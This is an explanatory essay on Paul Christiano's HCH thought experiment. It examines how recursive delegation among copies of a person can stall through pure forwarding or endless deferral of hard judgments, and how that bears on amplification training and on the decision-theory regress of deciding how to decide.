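# Buck-passing and endless regress when people can delegate to copies of themselves

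## People who can consult copies of themselves

HCH, short for "Humans Consulting HCH", is a thought experiment from AI alignment, the field concerned with making AI systems do what people want. In it, a person answers questions with the help of a machine that gives exactly the answer the same person would give if they had the machine too. In effect, the person can consult a copy of themselves, who can consult another copy, and so on with no specified limit. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, devised HCH to define a particular person's best judgment and to give AI developers a target for training. Its weakness is that each copy can pass the work to another copy instead of doing it.

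### Considered judgment

Christiano developed HCH from an earlier idea, considered judgment, which he described in the essay *Implementing our considered judgment*. He begins with the fact that the answers to hard questions depend on the answers to other questions. The length of a flight, for example, depends on the weather, congestion at the destination and the crew, and how good the crew is depends on each of its members. Someone who wants to answer the original question correctly would like to know the other answers beforehand.

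Suppose a person has a few days to answer a question Q. They may reason, write programs, run experiments and talk to friends. They also have an oracle, an imaginary device that instantly answers any question. If they ask it another question Q′, it returns their considered judgment about Q′, which is whatever they would have written down at the end of the few days if they had started with Q′ instead, with the same access to the oracle.

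The definition refers to itself, which looks like cheating. A little notation shows that it isn't. Call the oracle's function J: it takes in a file with a question and puts out a file with an answer, each no bigger than a gigabyte. Let R[J] be the function that gives, for every question, the answer the person reaches after their few days with J available. Since the person can call J as often as they like, R[J] should be at least as good as J. If the two are equal,

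J = R[J],

then days of further thought leave every answer where it was, and J counts as the person's considered judgment. Mathematicians call such a J a fixed point. Brouwer's fixed point theorem, a classic result about continuous functions, guarantees that at least one exists so long as J may choose among answers at random, though it does not guarantee that there is only one.

Chess is the clearest example of what this makes possible. To decide whether White wins from some position, the person lists White's possible moves and asks the oracle, for each, whether White wins from the position that follows. If any answer is yes, White wins. Each answer comes from the same procedure applied one move later, and so on down to checkmates, which anyone who knows the rules can recognise. Provided the person takes some care over drawn games, every answer is correct, even if nobody involved is any good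 at chess. The person can do a very long computation the same way, by carrying out one step and then asking the oracle for the result of the rest.

Most questions can't be divided into parts so neatly, as Christiano admits. For a question like how best to get to the moon, his hope rests partly on the person also asking the oracle about method, such as which approach to take, what they have overlooked, and where a plan might fail.

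### Hugh and the tree

*Humans Consulting HCH* (Christiano 2018, first posted in January 2016) presents the idea in its simplest form. A man called Hugh has a machine that answers any question by perfectly imitating how Hugh would answer it if he had the machine. The name HCH is a recursive acronym, so spelling it out brings in another HCH, just as consulting the machine brings in another Hugh.

People usually picture this as a tree that grows downwards. In *Paul's research agenda FAQ*, which Christiano endorsed as a reasonable account of his research programme, Alex Zhu (2018) imagines people in boxes who break questions up and pass the pieces to people in other boxes. One copy working on one question is a node. Each question it puts to another copy is a subquestion, which opens a new node below. A node that answers without consulting anyone is a leaf. Answers travel back up the tree until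 the top node can answer the original question.

A node sees only its own question, any material that came with it, and the replies to its own subquestions. It may not know what its answer is for. From its point of view, replies arrive instantly. The non-profit Ought, which studied how people might solve problems this way, explains why in *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification*. If replies took real time, everyone in the tree would have to finish within the time given to the person at the top, and there would be no point in asking subquestions.

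In a richer version, called strong HCH, the copies can also talk to each other directly and share an external memory. Zhu reports that Christiano came to use "HCH" for this version, while most people use it for the plain version, where copies only ask and answer questions. Delegation is easiest to follow in the plain version.

### One multiplication, worked through

Ought illustrates the orderly case with the question "What is 351 × 5019?", for people who have fifteen minutes each. The person at the top splits 351 into 300, 50 and 1. They ask one copy for 300 × 5019 and get 1,505,700, then ask another for 50 × 5019 and get 250,950. They don't need help to see that 1 × 5019 is 5019. A third copy adds the three numbers, and the person at the top gives the total, 1,761,669, as their answer.

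Ought leaves the lower levels to the imagination. Here is one plausible way to fill them in for the first product:

```
351 × 5019  →  1,761,669
├── 300 × 5019  →  1,505,700
│   └── 3 × 5019  →  15,057
│       ├── 3 × 5000  →  15,000
│       └── 3 × 19  →  57
├── 50 × 5019  →  250,950
└── 1,505,700 + 250,950 + 5019  →  1,761,669
```

The copy working on 300 × 5019 sets two zeros aside and asks for 3 × 5019. A second copy splits 5019 into 5000 and 19 and asks for 3 × 5000 and 3 × 19. The copies that receive these are leaves, because they know the answers or can work them out in their heads. They return 15,000 and 57, which the second copy adds to get 15,057. The first copy puts the two zeros back, and 1,505,700 reaches the top.

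The delegation eventually stops because every subquestion is easier than the question it came from. It also matters that every node adds something, even if it's only a pair of zeros. The top node multiplied nothing harder than 1 × 5019, but it chose the split that gave the other nodes their subquestions.

In a 2018 talk, Ought described arithmetic as perhaps the easiest case that isn't trivial. There is a known rule for cutting a product into smaller products. Vaniver, a commenter on Christiano's post, sketched a case with no such rule. Hugh cannot prove a mathematical conjecture, but he sees that it would follow from three lemmas, so he asks copies to prove them. The copy working on the first lemma is also stuck, and asks for three smaller ones. The copy that gets the first of those proves it and sends the proof up. The copy above then either settles its own lemma or asks for more. Vaniver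 added that the work gets done wastefully, because the copies can't see into each other's branches and may prove the same lemma thousands of times.

### What the proposal is for

Christiano argues in *Implementing our considered judgment* that someone with a function that returned the right answer to any question could build a machine that queries it with "What should the machine do?" and follows the answer. Nobody can write such a function down. People's quick answers are often poor, and "what this person would think if they were wiser" is too vague to build anything on. HCH replaces that phrase with an exact one that requires only the person, the machine and the rule that connects them, without a theory of wisdom or of human values.

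In 2018 Christiano called HCH the best way he knew to specify "a human's enlightened judgment" precisely, though he said it had plenty of problems. An earlier version of the post, Arbital's *Humans consulting HCH*, calls it "a pretty problematic model" but adds that there weren't many contenders.

Zhu gives the most ambitious argument for expecting good answers. One copy can make some progress on a question, write it down, and ask another copy to continue from there, so a long enough chain of copies amounts to one person thinking for as long as the question requires. If the tree can stand in for one person thinking at length, it can stand in for a team, then a team of teams, and eventually the intellectual work of a whole economy.

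This argument concerns what is possible in principle, and it depends heavily on the assumption that thinking still works when divided into short pieces. Ought treated that assumption as an open research question. One of its hard cases is a problem from the middle of a mathematics textbook. An ordinary reader would reach that problem after solving many simpler ones and slowly building up the concepts. Copies with fifteen minutes each would have to write all of that down and pass it along, and the speaker admitted not knowing exactly how. Evan Hubinger raises a similar doubt about flashes of insight in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020). He counts the approach as a failure on capability if hard tasks need such flashes and trees of people can't reproduce them.

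Christiano himself raises the objection that a four-year-old's considered judgment about political economy would probably be no better than the child's first reaction, however many copies of the child took part. It is then unclear why an adult's should be better. He replies that adults know to ask "How should I approach this question?" and, over a few days, have time to use the answer. He thinks there is a good chance that this puts adults past some threshold the child has not reached. That seems plausible for chess and mathematics, where he finds the case fairly clear, but it is only a hope for politics or ethics.

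Nobody could run the tree itself, so the practical proposal is to train an AI to imitate it. In *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018), a person answers questions with the help of several copies of the current AI, while the AI learns to predict the answers they produce together. At first the AI's replies are noise, and the person can answer only easy questions. As the AI learns to copy those answers, the person can tackle slightly harder questions by splitting them up, and the AI then learns those answers too. If all goes well, the AI eventually approximates an exponentially large team of copies of the person.

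Hubinger explicitly identifies HCH as the limit of the training, which would take infinite data, an infinitely large model and infinite training time to reach. Real systems would fall short of that limit, and they would not contain a tree of people. The AI learns what answers the process gives and can find them in some other way. Christiano also defined a version of HCH for any actual prediction algorithm, as the algorithm's prediction of what a person would say after consulting that same version. It can't be more capable than the algorithm, and he suspected it would be less capable.

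In the first experiments, Christiano and colleagues used five toy tasks, such as finding the distance between two points in a network of 64, and the AI learned them almost as fast as one trained directly on the correct answers. But a hand-written program took the person's place, and it always split the questions properly. Christiano and colleagues say the results therefore don't show whether people can split up interesting real-world tasks. The results also don't show whether people would delegate sensibly, because the program could not delegate badly.

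### One policy for every copy

HCH resembles an office in which everyone can assign work to someone else, except that the people in an office differ from one another. A question that baffles one of them may be routine for another, so if a manager passes every problem down, each will sooner or later reach someone who deals with it.

In HCH, every copy starts from the same state of mind. Christiano holds the person and their surroundings fixed, so that each episode of thinking is "the same two days unfolding over and over again", with a different question and a different oracle function. Copies can differ only because of the question and the material in front of them. Ought treats the person as a policy, a rule that turns what a node sees into what the node does, with no memory carried over from one node to the next. The speaker said that this is a pretence with real participants, but it lets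 the system reuse what one person did when another would face exactly the same question and notes.

All the copies therefore share the person's habits, good or bad, such as checking sums before passing them up or trusting any reply that sounds confident. Asking a second copy is also a poor substitute for a second opinion, since a copy given the same question and material will tend to make the same mistake. The advantage is that one good instruction to the person would reach every node in the tree. Hubinger sees much of the hope for HCH in the fact that the whole tree is made up of people, whose behaviour developers can influence.

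Copies also share the person's habit of delegating. This did no harm in the multiplication example because each copy faced a smaller problem than the one above it, and at around 3 × 19 the person would ordinarily just answer. But the person's ordinary response to some questions may be to ask someone else. Richard Kennaway pointed out in a comment on Christiano's post that if the real Hugh would respond by asking the machine, a perfectly simulated Hugh must do the same. If every copy passes the question to another, none of them works on it.

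## Handing the question on unchanged

The simplest way for a tree of copies to fail is for the person to pass on exactly the question they received and return exactly the reply that comes back. This is pure delegation. In Christiano's notation, where J is the oracle and R[J] gives the person's answers when they can consult it, the person delegates purely on a question Q when

R[J](Q) = J(Q)

for every possible J. The question goes down with no word or attachment changed, and the reply comes up with nothing added, removed or checked. A person may do this on some questions only. They might work out 3 × 19 in their head and forward anything about euthanasia.

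Handing the question on unchanged can seem reasonable. The oracle's reply is supposed to be the person's considered judgment, so a tired person at the top of the tree has little reason to prefer their own attempt. If the oracle is as good as it is supposed to be, forwarding the question is the best thing any single copy can do, and it takes no effort. But the oracle can only return what some copy has worked out, and if every copy reasons the same way, none of them works out an answer.

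### Why every copy does the same

The argument that nobody ever answers needs three premises:

1. Every copy follows the same policy.
2. What the policy does depends only on what the node sees, which is the question and the material that came with it.
3. A copy that delegates purely gives the next copy exactly what it saw itself.

Suppose the first copy hands Q on unchanged. The second copy then sees what the first saw and, since it has the same policy, hands Q on too. The same is true of every later copy, so no copy ever works on Q.

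Kennaway raised this problem in his comment on *Humans Consulting HCH* when he asked how the recursion bottoms out. The other half of his dilemma is that the machine goes unused if the real Hugh doesn't ask it. Kennaway then supposed that the chain does end, at level n, with a Hugh who answers without consulting anyone. He asked what difference between that Hugh and the one directly above lets him act differently, and whether he knows he is at level n. He also asked what anyone gains over the first Hugh answering directly if all the others only relay the level-n Hugh's answer.

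Vaniver, replying to Kennaway, conceded the point for pure delegation. A Hugh who passes the question on unchanged builds "an infinite tower that never does any work". Vaniver counted this among many strategies that fail, but argued that Hugh has better ones.

That seems right, because the dilemma applies only if the question stays the same. When multiplying 351 by 5019, the top copy consults the machine and the copy given 3 × 19 does not, because they see different questions. Kennaway's follow-up questions are harder to dismiss, since they also apply to schemes that end the chain.

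### No answer, or any answer at all

What HCH returns for a forwarded question depends on how one reads the definition. One can read it as a procedure to run, in which case pure delegation is this program:

```
answer(Q):
    return answer(Q)
```

The program never halts. On a real computer it would run until it ran out of memory or somebody stopped it. The convention that replies arrive instantly doesn't help, because it only removes the waiting, and no node in the chain supplies any content for a reply.

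One can also read the definition as Christiano wrote it, as the condition J = R[J] on answers. For someone who forwards every question, R[J] is J, so every function satisfies the condition. This includes a function that answers every question correctly and one that answers "Tuesday" to every question. The condition therefore allows every possible answer to Q. If answers can be up to a gigabyte long, the number of possible answers has about 2.4 billion digits.

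Christiano meant the condition to express stability under reflection, but pure delegation meets it without any thought having taken place.

The two readings are closer than they look. If "no answer" counts as a value that J may take, it is also a solution, because someone who gets no reply and passes that back gives no reply. It is also the solution that running the program produces. Theorists of programming languages conventionally choose this solution when a recursive definition has several. The convention makes the choice among solutions less arbitrary, but Q still has no answer.

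Brouwer's theorem supports Christiano by guaranteeing at least one solution if J may answer at random, though this settles less than one might hope. For a yes-or-no question, let p be the probability that the oracle says yes. The person, given that oracle, also says yes with some probability, which can be plotted against p on a square graph. The graph is a flat line if the person ignores the oracle, and a line falling from 1 to 0 if the person asks the oracle and says the opposite. Any unbroken curve from the left side of the square to the right must meet the diagonal, where the person and the oracle say yes equally often, and the point where it does is a fixed point. Brouwer's theorem extends this to the probabilities of all answers to all questions at once.

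The contrary person also shows why the answers may have to be random. This person always says the opposite of what the oracle says, so neither a fixed yes nor a fixed no can match the person's answer. The oracle and the person say yes equally often only if the oracle says yes half the time.

If someone always passes the question on unchanged, the graph is the diagonal, so every point on it is a fixed point. The theorem guarantees that a fixed point exists, which is already clear in this case, but gives no way to choose among them.

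In the comments on *Humans Consulting HCH*, Vladimir Slepnev raised the general worry with Christiano that the process probably has many fixed points, some of them weird. He asked whether an approximation of HCH would lead to the right one. Christiano agreed that if the queries aren't well-founded, specifying the person determines only a class of solutions, not what HCH is. He thought that if the class contains a bad solution, somebody has to rule it out, and he wouldn't count on a method just happening to find the right one.

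Queries are well-founded when each question leads only to questions that are smaller in some sense, and no chain of ever smaller questions goes on forever. There is then exactly one solution, because the person answers the smallest questions without delegating, those answers determine the answers to the next smallest, and so on. Forwarding a question Q unchanged violates the first condition, because Q is not smaller than itself.

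The damage can also spread to questions the person does real work on. Suppose someone has to decide whether a hospital should offer assisted dying. They ask the oracle whether assisted dying is ever right, then carefully apply the reply to the hospital's circumstances. If every copy forwards the general question, the answer about the hospital depends on whatever the oracle happens to reply.

### What happens in training

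An AI trained to imitate the tree would not hang. In the scheme of Christiano and colleagues, the person consults copies of the current AI, which reply at once, and each round of training carries out only one step of decomposition, so the infinite tower never appears. What follows is derived from their training rule, not from an experiment.

If the person forwards a question to a copy of the AI and returns the reply, the training target is the AI's own current answer, so training corrects nothing. Christiano and colleagues require the person working with the copies to do better than one copy alone, and pure delegation does no better. They say that even ten copies doing 10% better would give a useful signal.

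The mathematics is short. X gives each possible answer a a probability X(a), and training nudges X towards the answers in the data. When the data are samples from X itself, an answer that X gives 70% of the time turns up 70% of the time, and the nudges cancel. The average nudge is

Σ X(a) ∇ log X(a) = ∇ Σ X(a) = ∇ 1 = 0,

where ∇ stands for the direction in which to change X's internal settings. The last step holds because probabilities always add up to 1. Any particular batch of samples will still push X a little one way or another, so its answer may drift, but the drift has nothing to do with whether the answer is right.

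Some details of the real set-up complicate this but don't solve the problem. The experiments drew their targets from an average of X over roughly the last 1,000 batches, so forwarding a question would move X towards its own recent average. X also uses the same settings for all questions, so what it learns about related questions may change its answer to Q, perhaps for the better. But the training on Q would neither confirm an improvement nor undo a change for the worse. To save the person effort, the scheme also trains a second model to predict the person's decisions and uses it to produce most of the data. That model can copy text from earlier steps, so it would probably learn a habit of forwarding very easily.

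Christiano's earlier training scheme, in *Implementing our considered judgment*, would fail in a slightly different way. A predictor learns from a log of questions, each followed by its "correct" answer. About one time in a hundred, the person works through a question with the predictor's help, and the result goes into the log. If the person just forwards the question to the predictor, its guess is logged as the correct answer. Suppose the same yes-or-no question comes up repeatedly, and the predictor answers yes with a probability equal to the share of yes answers in the log. If the log starts with one yes and one no, this is Pólya's urn, in which someone repeatedly draws a ball at random and returns it with another of the same colour. The share of yes answers converges, but its limit is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The predictor would seem to be converging on an answer,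 but where it settled would depend on chance in the first few guesses.

### What could make one copy stop

The argument for endless forwarding fails only if one of its premises is false. Copies of one person always share a policy, so to avoid forwarding endlessly they must either see different things or act partly at random.

The most obvious way to give each copy a different input is to add a level counter. If each question carries a number, a copy can know its level, which answers Kennaway's question about whether the last Hugh knows that he is last. But the number only allows copies to behave differently and doesn't make them do so. A person who habitually adds one and forwards the question will do so at level 5 and at level 5,000, although no two copies see the same input.

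Hubinger's *Weak HCH accesses EXP*, a proof about how hard a problem the plain version of HCH could solve in principle, uses a counter that works. The person has to find out whether a certain computer program ends by accepting its input, and the program may run for an exponentially long time. The top copy works out a number of steps by which the program must have finished, and asks for its state at that step. A copy asked about step i asks three questions about step i − 1: what state the program was in and what symbol it was reading, what symbols were to the left, and what symbols were to the right. It uses the replies to work out one step of the program. A copy asked about step 0 gives the starting state without asking another copy.

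The copies pass the original problem down the whole tree unchanged, and the tree still solves it. The number falls towards a value at which the person answers directly, and every copy on the way does one step of the work. Without those steps, the countdown would still end the chain, but the copy at 0 would answer alone and the rest would only relay its answer. Kennaway's question about what anyone has gained would then have no good answer.

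Added context, much like a counter, makes the copies' situations differ, but how a copy responds depends on the person. A copy might attach a note saying that neither it nor the three copies above it could answer. The next copy might read the note and decide that it's time to try, or might conclude that handing the question on is sensible and add a line to the note.

The remaining possibility is that the person decides at random, say by tossing a coin, whether to forward the question. The copies can then act differently while following the same policy and seeing the same question, but only if each copy's toss is independent of the others. Christiano's definition holds the person's surroundings fixed, so a coin in the person's pocket would land the same way for every copy, and if the first forwarded the question, all of them would. However, when *Implementing our considered judgment* describes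 a working system, it assumes a source of randomness that the predictor can't foresee.

### Forwarding nine times out of ten

Suppose each copy independently forwards the question with probability 0.9 and otherwise answers it alone. The chance that the first n copies all forward it is 0.9ⁿ, which is about 35% for ten copies, 1% for 44, and less than one in 37,000 for a hundred. This chance shrinks to zero as n grows, so the chain ends with probability 1. On average it takes 1/0.1 = 10 copies, counting the one who answers.

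Now suppose that one person working alone would get the question right 60% of the time. Whichever copy stops the chain is one person working alone, so the answer that travels back to the top is right 60% of the time. The fixed-point condition gives the same result. If r is the chance that the oracle is right, then

r = 0.9r + 0.1 × 0.6,

and the only solution is r = 0.6. On average nine copies have done nothing except pass a message along. With a forwarding probability of 0.999 the average chain would be 1,000 copies long and the answer no better. Only at a probability of exactly 1 does the equation turn into r = r, which any value satisfies.

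Chance therefore stops the process from running forever and removes the ambiguity, but the answer is only as good as one unaided person's. An imitator would end up at the same level. If it learned its target perfectly in each round, it would close a tenth of the remaining gap between its answers and the unaided person's each time, leaving less than 1% of the original gap after 44 rounds.

Research on AI models trained on their own output has found a similar anchoring effect. *Convergence and Stability Analysis of Self-Consuming Generative Models with Heterogeneous Human Curation* (2025) analyses models trained repeatedly on a mix of fixed reference data and outputs that people have selected. In one case, once the share of reference data passes a threshold, each round of training brings any two starting models closer together, so they all converge on a single fixed point. The reference data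 corresponds to the unaided answers in the forwarding case. The parallel is loose, because selection by people also changes what the model learns from, and because any share of unaided answers above zero is enough in the forwarding case.

The calculation assumes that whether a copy forwards the question is unrelated to how good its own answer would have been, which isn't always true. Suppose a person looks for a proof, finds one in a tenth of attempts, and forwards the question otherwise. If luck plays a part in each attempt, the chain again takes ten copies on average, but now it ends with a valid proof. Forwarding works as a way of retrying here because a person can recognise a proof when they have one. If a good answer and a bad one feel equally convincing, the copy that stops is no more likely to be right than the others, and the figure goes back to 60%.

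### What does not count as pure delegation

A person can reasonably ask the same question they were given if they then judge the reply instead of returning it untouched. Christiano suggests this in *Implementing our considered judgment* for questions like "What is the best X?" The person searches for a good X, then puts the original question to the oracle, and adopts the reply only if it beats their own best guess.

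Christiano and colleagues used the same trick in one of their toy tasks, finding the shortest path from x to y in a network. When asked for the first stop on the path, the program that stands in for the person begins by asking the same question. It then gets a second candidate, either by asking again or by picking a random neighbour of x. It checks that each candidate is next to x, and if both are, it asks for their distances to y and returns the closer one.

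A simplified version shows why this is so unlike forwarding. Say x has two neighbours, one of them right, and the program compares the AI's reply with a neighbour picked at random. If the distances are reliable, the result is wrong only when both candidates are wrong. An AI that is right with probability r therefore gets a target that is right with probability

1 − (1 − r)/2 = (1 + r)/2.

Starting from 0, the figure rises to 50%, 75%, 87.5% and on towards 100%, the only fixed point. The same question is passed down unchanged in every round, and the error halves each time.

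The path-finding rule would never halt if it were run as a procedure, because its first step is to ask itself the question it is trying to answer. It works in training because the current AI replies at once, however badly, and comparing replies eliminates some of the bad ones. So a policy can be useless as a program and still settle on a single good answer as a fixed point. Whether it does depends on the quality of the comparison. Christiano calls the "best X" method dangerous, and he worries that a search through many candidates may select one that is very persuasive but inaccurate. The AI can learn to measure distances in a network of 64 points, but most questions of value have no equivalent measure.

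Real decomposition differs from pure delegation in the content of the questions passed down the tree. The number of subquestions is a poor test, because a copy that asks only one can still be dividing up the work. For example, the copy given 300 × 5019 did so when it asked only for 3 × 5019.

Rewording a question before passing it on is harder to classify. A copy asked whether it is wrong to lie to a dying patient might ask another whether deceiving the terminally ill is immoral, and return the reply unchanged. By the strict definition this isn't pure delegation, since the next copy sees different words and could respond differently. Sometimes rewording helps, as when someone turns a muddled question into a clear one that the next copy can answer. But if the new question is no easier than the old, the next copy has the same reason to reword it and pass it on, and the chain can continue without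 any two copies seeing the same wording.

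## Endless deferral of hard judgments

Copies can also go on deferring forever when each asks a new question and has a sensible reason for asking it. Suppose the first copy has to decide how much the interests of future people should count against those of people alive now. Philosophers have no agreed method for settling this, and a careful person would rather not guess, so the first copy asks a second how to approach the question. The second can think of several approaches and asks a third how to tell which approaches are good. The third knows that people disagree about this as well, and asks a fourth what would settle such a disagreement. Each question is more general than the last, and no copy has yet addressed the original one.

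Endless deferral differs from pure delegation in that every copy has thought about its question, noticed something the answer depends on, and asked another copy about it, planning to use the reply. A program that followed the chain would still never halt, because every copy is waiting for a reply that depends on a later one.

Christiano's condition J = R[J] doesn't pick out an answer either. Suppose each copy faithfully applies whatever reply it gets. Then these two sets of answers are equally stable:

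| Question | One set of answers | Another set of answers |
|---|---|---|
| How much should future people count? | As much as people alive now | Less, the later they live |
| How should I approach this? | Reason from impartial principles | Start from what people care about |
| How do I tell a good approach? | An impartial observer would choose it | It fits people's firmest convictions |

Each answer follows from the one below it, and both columns could continue the same way forever. The copies do have to reason when they apply the replies, but the same reasoning would support either column.

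Training an AI to imitate the copies wouldn't help. Suppose the AI learns the person's answers perfectly in each round. After one round, its answer about future people depends on the untrained AI's answer about approaches. After two rounds, it depends on the untrained AI's answer about how to recognize good approaches, and after ten rounds, on an answer ten levels away. The untrained AI's answers are noise at every level, so more training only changes which noisy answer the result depends on.

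### Why no copy seems entitled to stop

The argument that the chain can't properly end has three premises:

1. To answer its own question well, each copy must first judge a further question.
2. All the copies are equally able.
3. The further question is never easier in the respect that matters, which is whether the person can responsibly answer it without asking anyone.

Suppose the top copy is not entitled to answer unaided. Only greater ability or an easier question could entitle the second copy to do so, and it has neither. So the second copy isn't entitled to answer unaided either, and the same reasoning applies to every copy after it.

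A real person may well stop delegating without a good reason to, since someone who is tired or bored will eventually write down a best guess. HCH will then return an answer, but the answer will rest on a guess about some remote question of method, made by a copy who was no better placed to guess than the top copy was about future people.

The argument also works in reverse. If a copy far down the chain may answer on its own judgment, and its question is no easier than the original, then the top copy could have done the same, and the chain was unnecessary.

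### What arithmetic and chess have that ethics may lack

The copies who multiplied 351 by 5019 were equally able as well, and it did them no harm, because their questions kept getting easier.

A mediocre chess player may have no better idea who is winning after a move than before it. But if the rules limit the length of a game, each move brings it closer to a checkmate or a draw. So a subquestion helps if it is closer to a case the person can settle, even if it looks just as hard.

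Parts of the question about future people are like this. One copy can estimate how many people will be alive in 500 years, and another can work out what a given discount rate implies. If a life counts for 1% less with each year that passes before it is lived, a life 500 years from now counts for

1/1.01⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 1/145

of a life today. At a rate of zero it counts in full. Any copy can do this sum, but the sum doesn't tell anyone which rate is right. Once the copies have answered all the factual and arithmetical parts, the judgment that made the question hard is still there, and it is no smaller than before.

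Asking about approaches doesn't obviously bring the person any closer to a settled case, because nothing shrinks with each question the way the number of remaining moves does in chess. The chain could end at a principle plain enough for a copy to accept without asking anyone, such as that a good approach must not contradict itself. But both columns in the table seem consistent, so that principle wouldn't help the copy choose between them.

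The weakest premise may be that each copy must settle a further question before answering its own. People are often surer of a particular verdict than of any theory that would justify it. Most would say, without first needing an account of good approaches, that it is wrong to bury poison that will kill a village in 300 years. A copy can give that verdict without delegating further. The verdict rules out the view that future people count for nothing, though it doesn't settle how much they count. A copy that asked for verdicts on particular cases would therefore get further than one that kept asking for methods, at least until the verdicts conflicted and somebody had to weigh them.

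### Whether asking for methods improves judgment

Christiano expects questions about method to help. The person in *Implementing our considered judgment* can ask directly for a good approach or search through methods systematically. To search, they divide the possible methods into two classes, ask copies for the best result each class can produce, and compare the two results. The copies divide their classes in the same way. Christiano also mentions a brute-force search over ways to do a brute-force search.

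This is a good plan if the person can tell which of two results is better. In a knockout tournament of 1,024 candidate answers, the best one has to win ten comparisons in a row. If the person makes each comparison correctly 95% of the time, and mistakes are independent, the best answer wins the tournament with probability 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. If the person can only guess, it wins one time in 1,024, which is no better than picking an answer at random. For future people, choosing between two well-argued answers is very nearly the original problem. The mistakes wouldn't be independent either, because one person's prejudice would bias every comparison the same way.

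Christiano answers part of this by suggesting that the person can repeat comparisons in different ways, ask whether each step might introduce an error, and go extremely slowly. He likens the problem to computing with parts that sometimes fail, where checking is worthwhile only if it removes errors faster than it adds them. He intuitively thinks a careful person can meet that condition. That seems right for arithmetic, where a person can check a sum by a second method and see whether the totals agree, but two methods of reaching a moral conclusion may agree because they share an assumption the person has never thought to question.

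Delegating questions about method also raises the difficulty that Ought found with the mathematics textbook. Someone halfway through a problem who wants to ask a copy how to continue would have to write down everything they have tried, because the answer depends on it.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, another AI researcher, challenged Christiano on a related point in *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal* (2018). He imagines a program that plays Go slightly better if it runs for longer. Engineers train a second program to jump straight to the state that the first reaches after 100 steps, let it continue from there, and repeat the process. This won't produce an arbitrarily good player if the original program couldn't become one by running longer, and the set-up has no outside measure of whether the moves are improving. AlphaGo, which beat the best human players, had such a measure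 in its wins and losses.

Christiano agreed that HCH-style methods do no better than letting a person think for as long as they like. He didn't regard this as a strong objection, because he thinks people "will eventually converge to good enough answers", even if each has only a short time to think. Much of the disagreement is about whether he is right to expect this. Convergence would stop the chain of delegation, but people can also converge on a bad answer, as when someone thinks for a thousand years and ends up certain that future people don't matter. We therefore need some reason besides agreement among the copies to believe that the person's thinking tends towards good answers.

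Charlie Steiner, who has also written about HCH, doubts that the tendency is strong enough in philosophy. He imagines giving each copy about two weeks, and observes that people on average don't make much philosophical progress in that time. If the person starts out in an unproductive frame of mind, every new copy starts out in it too. The person at the top then uses that frame to divide up the problem and interpret the replies.

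A person who knows about this danger might send copies to look for arguments that could change their mind. Steiner expects the copies to often bring back arguments that appeal to that person's psychology strongly enough to survive being passed from copy to copy, whether or not they are true. He concludes that HCH depends heavily on philosophical luck.

A person who has never seriously considered that today's decisions affect which people will exist might ask a copy, "What have I overlooked about future people?" The copy has overlooked the same thing. It may find the idea in a book, since Christiano lets the person do research, but it will choose which books to open and which arguments to take seriously by the same habits that led it to miss the idea before.

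Solitary philosophers face this danger too, since thinking that would go wrong in HCH might also go wrong over a long career. But most philosophers have colleagues who find their favourite premises absurd, and they remember much that they could never fit into a written question. Steiner's doubt seems justified if each node is a single person, but less so if it is a group whose members disagree. The doubt also doesn't show that deferral is always useless, because a copy may happen to find the right book, and one good argument that reaches the top might be enough.

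### Deciding how to decide

Philosophers and economists worried about a similar regress long before HCH. Anyone who makes a decision uses some method, and choosing that method is another decision. In *Deciding How to Decide* (1991), Holly Smith asks whether this creates a regress problem at all. Lin (2014), in *On the regress problem of deciding how to decide*, accepts that people do stop at some point in daily life, and sees the problem as explaining what makes it rational to stop.

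The economist Barton Lipman approached this problem from the theory of limited rationality. Economists sometimes explain poor choices by saying that good ones take effort, and that people strike the best balance between effort and result. But finding that balance is also hard, and it seems odd to assume that people who can't find the best action can find the best way of looking for one. In *How to Decide How to Decide How to*, Lipman (1991) set out to show that the assumption is consistent.

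In his example, a person can take either $100 or a bet that pays $200 if a particular 500-digit number is not prime and nothing if it is. The person can choose at once, try to test the number, or buy a book of algorithms for testing it. They may not know which of these is worth the effort, and they may also be unsure which method to use to find out.

Lipman builds a series of ever larger sets of options. He starts with the actions a person can take and adds the procedures for choosing among them. The person may be uncertain about these procedures, so Lipman adds procedures for resolving that uncertainty, and so on. He asks whether the series ever reaches a set that already includes every way of resolving the person's uncertainty about the options in it.

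Going through every finite level is not always enough. A procedure might perform one computation about the first level, another about the second, another about the third, and so on without end. This procedure belongs to no finite level, but it is an option once all the levels are in place. Lipman therefore continues the series into the transfinite numbers, which mathematicians use to keep counting after all the whole numbers. He proves that a long enough series always reaches a fixed point, a set to which the next step adds nothing. He argues that the person will choose whatever they perceive as the best option in that set. An economist can then treat the person as choosing optimally given their own perceptions, even if those perceptions are mistaken.

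Very little of this carries over to HCH. Lipman's fixed point is a complete set of options, while Christiano's is a complete assignment of answers, and the existence of the first doesn't show whether the second contains good answers. The economist, rather than the person making the decision, goes through the transfinite series. The proof doesn't construct the final set or show what the person will choose from it. Lipman's definition allows procedures that compute forever, although he notes that his results also hold without them.

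Lipman's decision-maker also starts with a gut sense of how good each action is and can always act on it without computing anything. A copy that refuses to answer a moral question from the gut has given up that way of stopping. In Lipman's model, thinking uses up time and effort, so the decision-maker has a reason to stop when another hour of testing is worth less than the hour. In HCH, replies arrive instantly. A copy spends some time writing a question and reading the answer, but it doesn't have to wait, even if years of thought went into the answer, so the usual economic reason to stop deliberating almost disappears.

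One of Lipman's smaller results does apply. In his model, no procedure can resolve the uncertainty about itself, so the person always has some doubts left. This suggests that a copy can't put off answering until it has settled every question about how it is answering, because nobody can settle them all, in HCH or elsewhere.

Thorstad's *Two Paradoxes of Bounded Rationality* (2022) offers a more useful way out. He considers someone deciding how much to save for retirement, who could first decide how to think about it, and before that, how to choose a way of thinking. He objects to answers like Lipman's because transfinite series of problems have little to do with real people's situations. He also rejects the popular answer that at some level one should settle for something good enough, because acting without further thought doesn't guarantee a good enough result, and one would also have to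 decide what counts as good enough.

Thorstad proposes judging each level separately. How much to save is one problem and how to think about saving is another, and each has its own right answer. The right answer to some higher problems may be to do nothing. Twelfth-order deliberation, for instance, might take too much effort and be too unreliable to be worth starting. On this view, a copy in HCH doesn't have to settle what makes an approach good before it can properly use one. A person can reason well about future people without a theory of good reasoning, just as they can speak grammatically without knowing any grammar.

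HCH largely removes one of Thorstad's two reasons for not going higher, the effort involved, but the other, unreliability, may be reason enough to stop. The person does better to rely on their opinions about future people if their opinions about methods for choosing methods are worse. The answer can be wrong even when stopping is rational, and Thorstad accepts that good decisions about how to think can lead to bad conclusions.

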